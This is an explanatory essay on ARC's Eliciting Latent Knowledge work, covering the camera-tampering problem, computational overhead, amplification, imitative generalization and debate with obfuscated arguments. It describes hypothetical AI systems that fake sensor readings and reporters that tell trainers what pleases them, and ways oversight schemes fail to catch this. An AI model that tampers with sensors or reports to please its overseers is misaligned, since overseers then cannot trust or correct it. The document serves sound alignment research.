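The post starts with sensor tampering. A camera may show smiling people because there are happy people in the room or because someone has fed it a convincing fake, so two different mechanisms can produce the same prediction. ARC hoped to detect tampering by looking inside the predictor for an unusual mechanism. That only works if an efficient algorithm can tell the two mechanisms apart. Christiano uses a test for prime numbers to show what it would be like if no such algorithm existed.

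The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime. It picks a random whole number *a* smaller than *n* and divides *a*ⁿ by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, the number passes. For *n* = 7 and *a* = 3, 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3, so 7 passes. For *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, 2¹⁵ = 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 fails. The test is fast because a computer can build up the power by repeated squaring. A 300-digit number takes about 1,000 squarings, whereas trying every possible factor up to its square root would take about 10¹⁵⁰ divisions.

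Every prime passes the test because it has no smaller factors, and almost every number that passes is prime. The exceptions that matter here are the Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass for every choice of *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. When a prime *p* does not divide *a*, *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For the factors of 561, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. So *a*⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of these factors that does not divide *a*, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If the factor does divide *a*, both remainders are 0. Since the remainders match for 3, 11 and 17, they also match for 561.

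The analogy with the camera runs as follows.

| Primality testing | Sensor tampering |
|---|---|
| A number passes the Fermat test | The predicted video shows smiling people |
| The number is prime | There are happy people in the room |
| The number is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the camera |
| A search for numbers that pass and also have property P | A search for feasible plans whose predicted video looks good |

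The danger comes from the search in the last row. If few primes have property P and many composite numbers do, the search may well return a Carmichael number. For example, suppose we search for a number above 100 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every *a*. No prime qualifies, and the smallest answer is 561. Similarly, a planner that looks for good videos may find tampering if that is easier than doing the job.

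The Fermat test computes one remainder, which depends on whether *n* is prime and what its factors are, without determining either. A predictor might similarly produce a picture of smiling people without any step in its computation that distinguishes real people from fakes. If no other efficient computation distinguishes them either, a developer can still reward the reporter for honest answers, and an honest reporter would get a perfect score, but "gradient descent simply can't learn how to do it". A network can do only a limited amount of computation for each answer, and no reward can make it carry out a calculation that needs exponentially more.

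ARC concludes that all the approaches in the ELK report would fail in this case. Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, would also fail, because researchers who understood the network would still have no usable test for tampering. Debate between AIs, and other schemes that break a task into parts that people can check, have the same problem if the best way to plan uses such a predictor. Christiano notes that these schemes might at least fail by producing weaker systems, without tampering.

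Under the ELK rules, a breaker has to show that the model knows the right answer, and it is doubtful that this predictor does. Christiano accepts that one could therefore decline to call this an alignment failure. He advises against it because the AI would still disempower people, and because "knowledge" is so vague that researchers could use it to excuse any failure they don't understand.

### How far the primality example goes

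Efficient tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers. The Miller–Rabin test takes a number that has passed the Fermat test and keeps halving the exponent. For 561 and *a* = 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. So 67² leaves 1, and if 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 is composite. Another test uses the fact that, for a prime *n*, (*a* + X)ⁿ and *a* + Xⁿ are equal as polynomials modulo *n*. Setting Xʳ = 1 for some small *r* keeps the calculation short, and composite numbers very probably fail the test. *Uncertainty can be Better than Certainty* (Brent, 2010) recounts that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test in 2002 that needs no randomness.

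The example is therefore counterfactual, as Christiano says. He had no case of two clearly distinct mechanisms with no known efficient way to tell them apart. But even where a good test exists, training may not find it. He sees no obvious automatic way to turn the Fermat test into a better one, and the better tests are more complex, so they could be much harder to learn. People had the Fermat test for a long time before they found a robust test in the 1970s.

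He would like a way to describe the stronger test using fewer extra parameters than the Fermat test itself has. For instance, it might be enough to point at certain parts of the Fermat test and say "randomize these parts". This is close to a small version of the overhead requirement. If the addition is smaller than the original, learning it will probably take no more compute than learning the original did, although one of the two problems may still be harder for gradient descent.

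ARC's main plan at the time was to show that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. Christiano gave perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. One reason to believe it is that it would be odd for a structure hidden in a computation to affect the output and yet be undetectable. But a claim about all possible computations would have consequences throughout mathematics, and such claims are usually false. The lack of counterexamples is only weak evidence for it, because nobody can say exactly what makes two mechanisms distinct.

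If the plan fails, the post offers other ways to deal with tampering:

- Developers could make the sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the job. Christiano finds it scary to rely on this, because the most capable AIs would in a sense still want to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them.
- They could make the sensors robust enough that nobody tampers with them by accident, and then argue that whatever proposes a deliberate attack can tell it from ordinary work, even if the predictor can't.
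- They could define what it means for an AI to know that it is tampering, design a method that works whenever the AI knows, and check that real systems understand their situation well enough.

In a later reply to a reader, ARC said that telling mechanisms apart is a subproblem of its current approach, and that it may be possible to solve ELK without it.

The learnability argument also applies only when a network needs exponential computation to produce each answer. A brute-force search through all short programs takes exponential time, but the program it finds might run quickly, so the argument doesn't rule out a method that runs such a search during training. The case against that method has to rest on the computation required for larger models and the temptation to use a method that requires less.

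### The same limit applies to the breaker

A breaker who rejects a method because it needs too much computation can't assume unlimited computation in their own stories. Christiano and colleagues follow this rule in an early round of the ELK game.

The builder suggests letting a trusted person operate the SmartVault and try to fool other people watching the video. The operator, not the observers, then labels what happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer on the training data, so the direct translator has an advantage.

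The breaker answers with a reporter that reasons perfectly in the human's Bayes net. In effect, it simulates an observer who checks all 100 vulnerabilities, so it matches every one of the operator's labels. This list is short, but perfect inference is intractable in general because the number of things a person might have thought of is exponentially large. For example, if the operator writes a message and encrypts it, an identical observer would need exponential time to recover it. A builder can reject this story because training could never produce such a reporter.

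In the repaired story, the reporter does the best inference it can, given the predicted video. This is enough for the breaker, because no training example favours the honest direct translator over this reporter. If the predictor forecasts the video correctly, it must have identified the vulnerability that the operator used, so a reporter making a similar effort should identify it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, both reporters give a wrong answer, since the direct translator has only the predictor's information to translate. Later, the AI may exploit something that no human model includes, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under harmless-looking conditions. Only the direct translator would report this exploit.

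The repair makes the breaker's claim less certain, because it assumes that a reporter can find on its own what the predictor found. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has important subtleties. A breaker can also go wrong by making the AI too weak. In *My research methodology*, Christiano lets a builder dismiss a failure story if the model in it can't speak a natural language or roughly understand what people want.

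### The case for ignoring cost at first

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organisation, have often worked in the opposite order. In *Unbounded analysis*, a page on the wiki Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that nobody knows how to write a program that would be a nice AI even on an impossibly large computer. He proposes splitting off pieces of that problem and first solving them assuming unlimited computing power.

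His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but he also thought he could prove that no machine could ever play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. A faster machine would not have helped him, since he lacked the idea of searching through possible moves. Claude Shannon supplied that idea in 1950, in the first paper on computer chess. His program for perfect play searches every legal continuation. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could finish it. From 1950 people knew what the work consisted of, though it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion.

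Anyone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power can't solve it with a limited amount either. Asking for a program, even one that nobody could run, also exposes empty definitions. A philosopher might write a formal-looking paper about the "ideal goodness" of a chess move and discover only when writing the code that the term specifies nothing. Yudkowsky credits this method with one of the turning points of alignment theory, Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI fully specifies an agent with unlimited computing power, which let researchers point to misalignment in a fully defined system for the first time.

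When a problem has a trivial solution, Yudkowsky recommends stating exactly what is wrong with the solution and adding a requirement that rules it out. For example, one MIRI problem asks how an agent could design a successor that keeps the agent's goals. With unlimited computation, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and see what it does, which removes the interesting part of the problem. The agent would have to be larger than the successor to do this, so the new requirement is that a solution must allow a successor that is no weaker than the agent. Yudkowsky also treats it as a warning sign when a paper is too easy to write.

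By this standard, ELK is in a worse state than chess was in 1950, because ARC admits in its replies that nobody has a solution even with enormous amounts of computation. A researcher at MIRI could therefore say that limiting computation makes people optimise a method before they know what it has to compute. In another forum debate about research methods, a critic of ARC complained that working only on difficulties one can state concretely assumes that stating them isn't the hard part. ARC answered that "concrete" need not mean formal, only that one can give examples and say which approaches they defeat. It also objected to a MIRI researcher in the same debate that a general sense of where the hard part lies may not have been tested enough against reality or formal reasoning.

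ARC argues that a slow solution may be no easier to find than a fast one, so looking for the slow one first may save no effort. The 47-year wait for a practical chess program harmed nobody, but a similar delay in alignment might. An unbounded solution to ELK might also work out the state of the diamond from scratch, without examining the predictor, which would leave open how to elicit an efficient model's latent knowledge.

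The two methods are less opposed than they sound. A limit on overhead is the kind of requirement that Yudkowsky tells researchers to add when an unbounded solution feels like cheating. Researchers can also allow more computation overall and still compare the aligned method with an unaligned benchmark. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Christiano assumes an efficient optimiser and then considers a naive version that needs far more computation. He uses the naive version in the unaligned benchmark as well, which gives a terrible AI that relies on brute-force search but that people could run. An aligned method may then be just as slow and still count as competitive.

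## Testing methods that raise human understanding to the model's level

If people can't tell whether a plan leaves the diamond in the SmartVault, developers could try to teach them what they are missing. An operator who understood everything the predictor has learned could label even the most complicated plans correctly, and a reporter that imitated less informed people would then do badly in training. Several proposals try this, and the main question is how much computation the teaching takes.

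Christiano and colleagues define the limit in an appendix. The modified training must use a similar amount of computation to the benchmark's, the trained model must run in similar time, and its forecasts must be about as good when nobody asks it a question. It must also never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. They don't quantify "similar". The first three conditions limit computational overhead, since lost accuracy counts as extra compute, and the fourth is the alignment requirement.

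### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification trains an AI to answer questions that are too hard for a person to answer directly. A person breaks a question into subquestions and keeps breaking those down until each is simple enough to answer without help. To find out whether a plan keeps the diamond safe, the person might ask what each motor does and whether anything passes in front of the camera. Debate, in which two models argue against each other before a human judge, relies on a similar idea. Researchers hope that training stays safe if people can check the smallest pieces themselves.

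Doing all this by hand would be far too slow. If every question splits into *b* subquestions and the splitting continues for *d* levels, there are *b*ᵈ questions at the bottom. Splitting into four subquestions for ten levels gives 4¹⁰, or about a million. At 15 minutes per question, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 131 years to answer them. Two more levels would multiply the time by 16.

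Training a model to imitate the tree is meant to remove this labour. The first model learns to imitate a person who answers simple questions unaided. The person then takes slightly harder questions, splits each into four, asks the model all four and combines its answers. A second model learns to imitate the result. Each round adds a level, so the eleventh model imitates a tree with ten levels of splitting. If each round needs 10,000 examples at 15 minutes each, all eleven rounds take 27,500 hours, or about 14 working years. After that, the last model answers each new question in a single run. Two more levels add two and a half years of work, because the labour now grows in proportion to *d*.

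These figures are based on the assumptions that 10,000 examples are enough, that every model imitates accurately, and that one run of a network can give the same answer as a million small steps. The last assumption is much bigger than the others, and *My research methodology* describes a case where it fails. An AI learns how the physical world works from many videos, as gradient descent searches through possible models until it finds a good one. This search takes far more computation than the network can do for a single answer, a hundred billion times as much if training takes 10²⁶ operations and an answer takes 10¹⁵. Its intermediate results are also too complex and numerous for the network to memorise, so there seems to be no way to break the search into pieces that an assistant could take over. Running the whole tree for every question would avoid memorising anything, but it would bring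 back the computational overhead of *b*ᵈ.

### Gradient descent may be more efficient than science

In the ELK game, after the breaker describes an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human model includes, the builder proposes using AI assistants to teach people such facts. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their picture of the world, including reading a book or considering an argument. If assistants made this much faster, an operator could learn about the transistors, carry out the attack and label it correctly. A reporter that used the old human Bayes net would get that example wrong, even if it reasoned perfectly.

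Assistants might themselves be deceptive, and nobody has fully specified a safe way to train them. Christiano and colleagues ignore this problem for the sake of argument. They assume that the assistants do science and honestly describe the results as far as their abilities, time and resources allow.

The breaker answers that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent found the predictor's Bayes net because that net explained the training data well, whereas people extend their own Bayes net by making changes they understand. The steps of the two processes don't correspond, so there is no particular reason to expect both to need the same effort to acquire the same knowledge. Science may be more efficient for some kinds of knowledge and gradient descent for others. If the predictor has enough knowledge of the second kind, training assistants that can teach people all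 of it could take much more computation than training the predictor itself.

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape that a protein folds into. As an example, Christiano and colleagues compare training a more powerful successor with training a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second model would take significantly more compute to train. They can also imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, and people might know nothing about those networks except that they predict well.

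A developer who stays within budget gets a new kind of bad reporter, one that does the best inference it can in the best Bayes net people could come to understand with that much computation. Suppose the benchmark takes 10²⁶ operations, teaching people everything the predictor has learned would take another 10²⁸, and the developer's budget allows only 10²⁵ extra. People learn part of it and use that to label the training examples. As far as they and their assistants can tell, the reporter answers every question correctly. Later the AI tampers with the sensors using a method from the part nobody learned, and the reporter answers that the diamond is safe. So the proposal is uncompetitive if the developer teaches people everything, because the overhead factor is 101, and it fails to produce an aligned AI if the developer stops at a factor of 1.1.

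Christiano and colleagues claim only that gradient descent could plausibly learn things that groups of people doing science can't. In a footnote, they accept that a builder might find a good argument that people can learn anything gradient descent can, which would undermine the counterexample. They don't see how the builder would do it, or how to refute a breaker who just says "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn some feature of the world in a particular way. Saying "no" is enough for the breaker to win under the rules of the game, but it is weak evidence about real science.

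Christiano and colleagues even give a case where science might be the method with less overhead. If an AI thought in atoms and people thought in solid objects, people could keep track of how the atoms make up the objects. They consider such a clean mismatch unlikely. They worry far more about messy ones, where the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones and people might not recognise them as concepts at all. They point out that researchers recognise some of the internal structure of large language models but fail to recognise much of it. They acknowledge that these models may still think mostly in human concepts that nobody has identified yet.

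The protein example also gives no figure for the gap. If explaining takes ten times as much computation as predicting, the method exceeds a limit of "only a small amount more computation" but would satisfy a bound that allows any constant factor. To show that the method fails the looser bound, the breaker needs more than one comparison between two models. It needs a series of ever larger predictors for which the ratio keeps growing. ARC later remarked that most realistic slowdowns can become arbitrarily bad in the worst case, which suggests that it expected such a series to exist.

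### Refusing or trusting an opaque model

An earlier essay, *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020), explains why a developer might end up with a model whose knowledge people can't check. It calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on other accessible information would also provide it. People can check what Alice says next but not what she is thinking, and they can see what is on a computer screen without knowing whether someone has compromised the computer. A model may learn about such hidden facts because they help it predict the visible ones. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, developers can train models only on accessible information but want models that also use the inaccessible kind.

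Developers could train a model to give correct answers where they can check and consistent, plausible answers where they can't. But the model can instead learn to give whichever answer will most please the person training it. That may be simpler to learn than how to put its hidden knowledge into words. A weak model would do it badly, but one that understands its own training well should score at least as high as an honest model. This is essentially the human simulator of the ELK problem, described a year and a half earlier.

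*My research methodology* presents this as a dilemma. Suppose a model predicts "off-screen" events, such as which code is running on a computer that no camera can see into. These predictions are economically useful and have no close substitute. A developer who distrusts the model and refuses to use it is no longer competitive, but one who trusts it may carry out a plan in which computers outside anyone's view hack the cameras and produce a convincing fiction. Amplification gives no access to the off-screen facts, so the developer cannot tell whether a plan does this.

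To show how much a developer loses by refusing, Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B tests, which compare two options on something easy to measure. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure, until its code was impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill was gone and nobody wanted to work there. He worries that people who rely on checkable proxies will lose just as quickly to AIs that take the whole situation into account.

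The comparison probably exaggerates, because real managers also use judgment, and people who refused an opaque AI could still use theirs. But Christiano also identifies an asymmetry that doesn't depend on the comparison. A good outcome requires people to have access to one particular fact, whether a plan leads to human flourishing, while a bad outcome requires only that an AI can pursue some long-term goal that benefits from gaining influence.

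He concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a scalable solution on its own, because some knowledge would never appear in the tree and so never reach the trained model. He didn't think this weakness was special to amplification, which he still called by far the best concrete strategy to scale up. He knew of no approach that made real progress on the problem, but he described his own argument as informal, with gaps that might allow a solution.

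One reviewer of the essay was more pessimistic and expected an inherent trade-off between safety and performance. An AI designed to make paperclips can reason directly about how to make them, but an AI trained by amplification is less effective because it has to work out what a person would come up with after thinking for some time. The reviewer expected any method of unlocking hidden knowledge to either reduce performance further or create a new vulnerability. If that is right, no method can both match the benchmark and be safe. The reviewer hoped instead for a period when only aligned superhuman AIs are in use, long enough to set up a defence against unaligned ones.

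### Making the predictor think in human concepts

People wouldn't need to learn alien concepts if the predictor never acquired any. One proposal sent to ARC adds a term to the training objective that rewards the predictor for having a human-compatible ontology, meaning a set of basic concepts that people share. In a simplified version, a model scores higher when people can study its "digital brain" more easily and find more interesting things there. A network with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose neurons match no familiar concepts.

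ARC replied that the argument about science and gradient descent already covers this proposal. The Bayes net that predicts best may be incomprehensible. A developer who rules it out gets worse forecasts and loses to a competitor who doesn't. To show that the proposal is competitive, a builder would have to show that every alien model has a comprehensible counterpart with the same performance and similar complexity.

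The proposer then asked whether other ideas for making the reporter honest would also slow the system down. ARC answered, as described earlier, that developers should leave the predictor unchanged and spend any extra compute on the reporter, which takes much less compute to run. If the reporter uses 10% as much compute as the predictor, as ARC guesses, doubling the predictor's compute would raise the overhead factor from 1.1 to 2.1.

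The cartoon version has problems besides cost. A model that scores higher when people find interesting things in it may develop neurons designed to look interesting, whether or not they contribute to its forecasts. ARC knew of no definition that would tie looking interesting to playing a part in the forecasts. It thought the proposal might work if the researchers studying the network were skilled enough, but then the success would be mostly due to them. It also thought the idea might work in practice if the loss of performance was small and developers agreed not to build the scarier kind of model, but it was looking for a solution that didn't depend on such an agreement.

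### Imitative generalization

If gradient descent is so good at finding knowledge, people could use it to improve their own picture of the world. This is the idea of imitative generalization, which Christiano and colleagues call speculative. It has three parts:

1. Developers define a space of changes that people could make to their Bayes net. A change may be far too large for one person to take in, so people have AI assistants to help them use it.
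2. They train a model to predict what forecasts people would make after adopting any given change.
3. They search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.

If *z* is a change, the search looks for the highest value of

log₂ P(*z*) + log₂ P(data | *z*)

where P(*z*) is how probable people consider the change, and P(data | *z*) is the probability that they would give to the observed data if they adopted it.

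People doing science have to reach new knowledge through steps they understand, and they may exhaust the computational budget first. Imitative generalization instead looks for the best change to the operator's Bayes net that can be found with the computation the benchmark's training would have used. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that developers can overcome the narrower technical difficulties, in which case the method stays within the budget by design. An operator who adopts the new Bayes net can label plans that no amount of science within that budget would have explained.

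The breaker wins on alignment. The builder hopes that the search will add, for example, a better theory of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the best Bayes net may have no such nodes, or it may keep them and change what they mean, which is just as bad, and worse if nobody notices. People could then predict the video very well without knowing how to label anything except the video itself.

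*My research methodology* explains why nothing in the search favors keeping the familiar concepts. Suppose the best change describes the world in terms of tiny particles, and the video can easily be read off from them. Someone could add a dictionary that says which particles make up the diamond. If people consider this dictionary about as probable as 1,000 coin tosses all landing heads, adding it lowers the first term of the score by 1,000. The forecasts were already as good as they could be, so the second term doesn't rise and the search leaves the dictionary out. Literally simulating every atom is impossible, but a model built from other unfamiliar concepts causes the same difficulty.

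A builder could forbid any change to the node for the diamond. That would partly impose human concepts on the model again, and the forecasts might suffer. The builder could also use gradient descent only for narrow subjects such as transistors, so that people never have to adopt an incomprehensible picture of the whole world. Christiano and colleagues mention this hope but don't pursue it, because they want a method that works when broad, incomprehensible models are extremely useful and AI systems can build them quickly.

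### Making dishonesty expensive

None of these methods reliably raises human understanding to the predictor's level, so the builder can accept the gap and try to make the human simulator harder to learn than the direct translator. One idea is to penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator has to contain a whole human Bayes net, while the translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But as the predictor grows, the human net stays the same size and translation can become more complicated without any obvious limit, so the penalty favours the simulator once the predictor is large enough.

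Penalising slow reporters is more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to reason through the human Bayes net, whereas the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. The translator may take a long time to read the relevant nodes if the predictor has 10¹³ of them, but a simulator that tries its best at hard problems takes longer too, and the translator's advantage from reusing the predictor's work may grow with the size of the AI.

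The breaker answers that the training questions may not include problems that are harder for one reporter than for the other. Both reporters might do equally badly on an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample much less discouraging than the others. They can't rule out a dataset for which answering honestly takes the least computation, and they leave the search for one to further research.

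### Why cost matters for one diamond

One critic reread the ELK report expecting to find a fundamental flaw in debate and amplification. The critic was surprised that the only counterexample was that they might need a lot of compute, which seemed like good news for both methods. The critic also found the SmartVault an odd setting for an argument about competition. The failure story seemed to depend on a mistake, since the reporter misses the tampering only because its developers gave it too little compute, and a well-designed system would require enough. Alternatively, the critic suggested, developers could use debate to choose the vault's actions, with a human judge deciding after hearing the arguments.

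Christiano and colleagues mention many potential problems with such methods and then assume that developers can solve them all, which explains the critic's surprise. They wanted to show that a severe difficulty remains even then, so the lack of other objections in that passage isn't evidence that the methods are otherwise sound. ARC doubted that teaching people would work even with unlimited compute.

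The advice to use enough compute is hard to follow because developers can't tell how much is enough. In the failure story, the training labels look right to everyone involved, so the developers have no sign that the reporter needs more compute. Debating the actions themselves has a similar weakness. If the judge approves only plans that the debaters can make understandable, the vault can't use any better plan that they can't explain, and the developers are again refusing to use the opaque model.

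The critic is right that, in the diamond example, an owner without competitors would have no reason to reject amplification just because it requires a lot of computation. But the owner would still need to know how much computation it requires and whether it works when given that much.

The table shows where each candidate fails. "Neither so far" means the breaker has no decisive counterexample, but nobody has shown that the method works.

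| Candidate | Fails on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People answer through the full tree of questions | Cost | Each question needs *b*ᵈ answers |
| Assistants teach people everything the predictor knows | Cost, plausibly | Science may need far more compute than gradient descent |
| Assistants teach people what the budget allows | Alignment | The reporter misses tampering that relies on the rest |
| Refuse to use the opaque predictor | Cost | Its predictions have no close substitute |
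| Trust the opaque predictor | Alignment | A plan may fake what the cameras show |
| Make the predictor use human concepts | Cost | The best forecasts may need alien concepts |
| Imitative generalization | Alignment | The best model may discard or redefine "diamond" |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Alignment | For large predictors, the human simulator is simpler |
| Penalise slow reporters | Neither so far | A suitable dataset might make honesty cheapest |

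## Testing debate between models

The proposals in the last section were meant to teach people what the predictor knows, which could take far more compute than training the benchmark. Debate needs little human labour, because two models argue about an answer and a person judges only the point where the argument ends. But the debaters' computation also counts towards the overhead, and the original version of debate doesn't limit it.

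### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two models, here called Alice and Bob. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train the models by having them play against each other.

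In one example debate about where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions beaches or the weather, because a debater who changes the subject loses. The full case for either answer is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, and the debate follows a single branch. If both sides always make their best move, the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between two Go champions is evidence about the opening move.

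Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, they hope that debaters will be about as capable as models trained without safety measures. Debate doesn't restrict the design of the network, and developers can stop the game after the first answer once training is over, so all the overhead could come during training. In a small experiment, two programs competed to convince a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

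### An easy job for the judge

To find out how much a debate can decide, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a program H that runs in polynomial time. If H answers questions alone, it can solve only problems that need polynomial time. If Alice may offer one statement for H to check, the game covers NP. If Bob may reply, Alice wins when she has a statement that H accepts whatever Bob says. With a polynomial number of turns, the right answer to a question *q* is "yes" exactly when

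∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(*q*, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever the reply, she has a further statement, and so on until H accepts. Formulas of this kind can express any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So with perfect debaters, a polynomial-time judge can decide any of these problems, including some for which every known method takes exponential time.

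For example, suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2²⁰⁰ and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after 200 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some additions and subtractions and test one number for primality. But an honest Alice has to know the exact total before the debate starts, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could finish.

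The theorem doesn't account for this because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect any practical learning algorithm to reach all of PSPACE.

Later work reduced the judge's work further. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the debate a judge has to read. For a calculation by a circuit of *s* logic gates, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough, which is 43 bits for a trillion gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the 40 bits of Bob's message, the output of that gate and its two inputs. This measure leaves out the work Alice does to write a trillion values and the work Bob does to find a mistake among them, so a developer can't use it to work out the overhead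 factor.

The debaters can't count the primes below 2²⁰⁰, but neither can the unaligned benchmark, so this is not an objection to debate. It would be much worse if a model could find the right answer with little compute and still lose the debate.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update* (2020). They had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics, and they found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For instance, they countered ambiguity with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate. But they found no way to stop obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither side can locate.

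Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to factor. A fast test shows that it is composite, so both debaters know it has prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but could reliably say which only if it could factor the number.

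Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". If A is false, only the first assertion is false, because in logic a false statement implies anything. If A is true, only the second is false. She can then split either assertion, P, by picking another fifty-fifty statement B and asserting "B implies P" and "if B implies P, then P". If P is true, both are true, and if P is false, exactly one is false. After *d* rounds there are 2ᵈ possible end points, only one of which is false.

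Bob knows that F is false but has to guess at every fork, so he reaches the flaw with probability 1/2ᵈ. The last column of the table shows how many such debates are needed for a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

| Rounds | Claims at the bottom | Chance of reaching the flaw | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | about 3,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in a million | about 3.1 million |
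| 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 1 in a trillion | about 3.3 × 10¹² |

Going through the bottom claims one by one would take about a third as many checks, which is still over a trillion in the last row. Alice only has to make 40 splits in each debate.

The judge can't solve this by ruling against Alice whenever Bob says her argument has a flaw he can't find, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. The steps the judge checks are always right in an honest argument and almost always right in an obfuscated one. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Two that Barnes and Christiano wrote out each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent claims are each 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is 74%.

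Some researchers had hoped that debaters could unpack small parts of a vast argument to show that the whole could be trusted. They now think this was too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, where a "yes" answer has a proof that a randomised program can check in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Debate may still help people verify an argument too large to check unaided, but that argument may have to be small relative to the computation used in training. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, since someone can break a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

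There is little evidence of how often this happens. Barnes and Christiano think they could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied, but when a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, they said they hadn't tested this systematically. They also doubt that RSA-2048 itself would be a problem, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than following the proof of a primality test. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments.

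Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument in advance, so each can quote an unsupported sentence from the other's. The reply was that this works but takes time proportional to the length of the argument.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a theorem about a protocol close to the reader's suggestion. The paper treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. The task is a calculation of T steps, some of which consult the oracle. For example, it might be a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, where somebody has to judge whether each study has a serious flaw. Alice writes down every step, Bob points to one he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

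With cross-examination, and if the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the costs are as follows, where *l* is the length of a question to the oracle:

- An honest debater needs O(T log T) steps.
- The judge needs O(*l* log T) steps.
- The judge consults people a fixed number of times, however large T is.

The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. Obfuscation fails because Alice has to write out the whole calculation, and Bob can go through it step by step. In effect, the honest debaters run the calculation and predict what people would say at each step that needs human judgement. Real people answer only the disputed question.

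The overhead relative to T is a constant times log T, which is not quite a constant factor but grows very slowly. The base-2 logarithm of T is about 40 when T is 10¹² and about 80 when T is 10²⁴. In a variant where Alice also proposes a solution and then justifies it, the stated bound is O(T). That is a constant factor, but it excludes the work of finding the solution.

But T is the length of an argument in which people could check every step, not the benchmark's compute. The benchmark may use learned shortcuts to reach the same answer in far fewer steps, *t*. Suppose *t* is 10¹² and the human-checkable version takes *t*² steps. Then T is 10²⁴, and even without the logarithm the debaters do a trillion times as much work as the benchmark. The theorem doesn't limit the ratio of T to *t*. At best, then, the debaters' compute is polynomial in the benchmark's, and a breaker can doubt even that,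 as with teaching people science. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that powerful systems may do fast calculations that have no human-checkable version of polynomial length.

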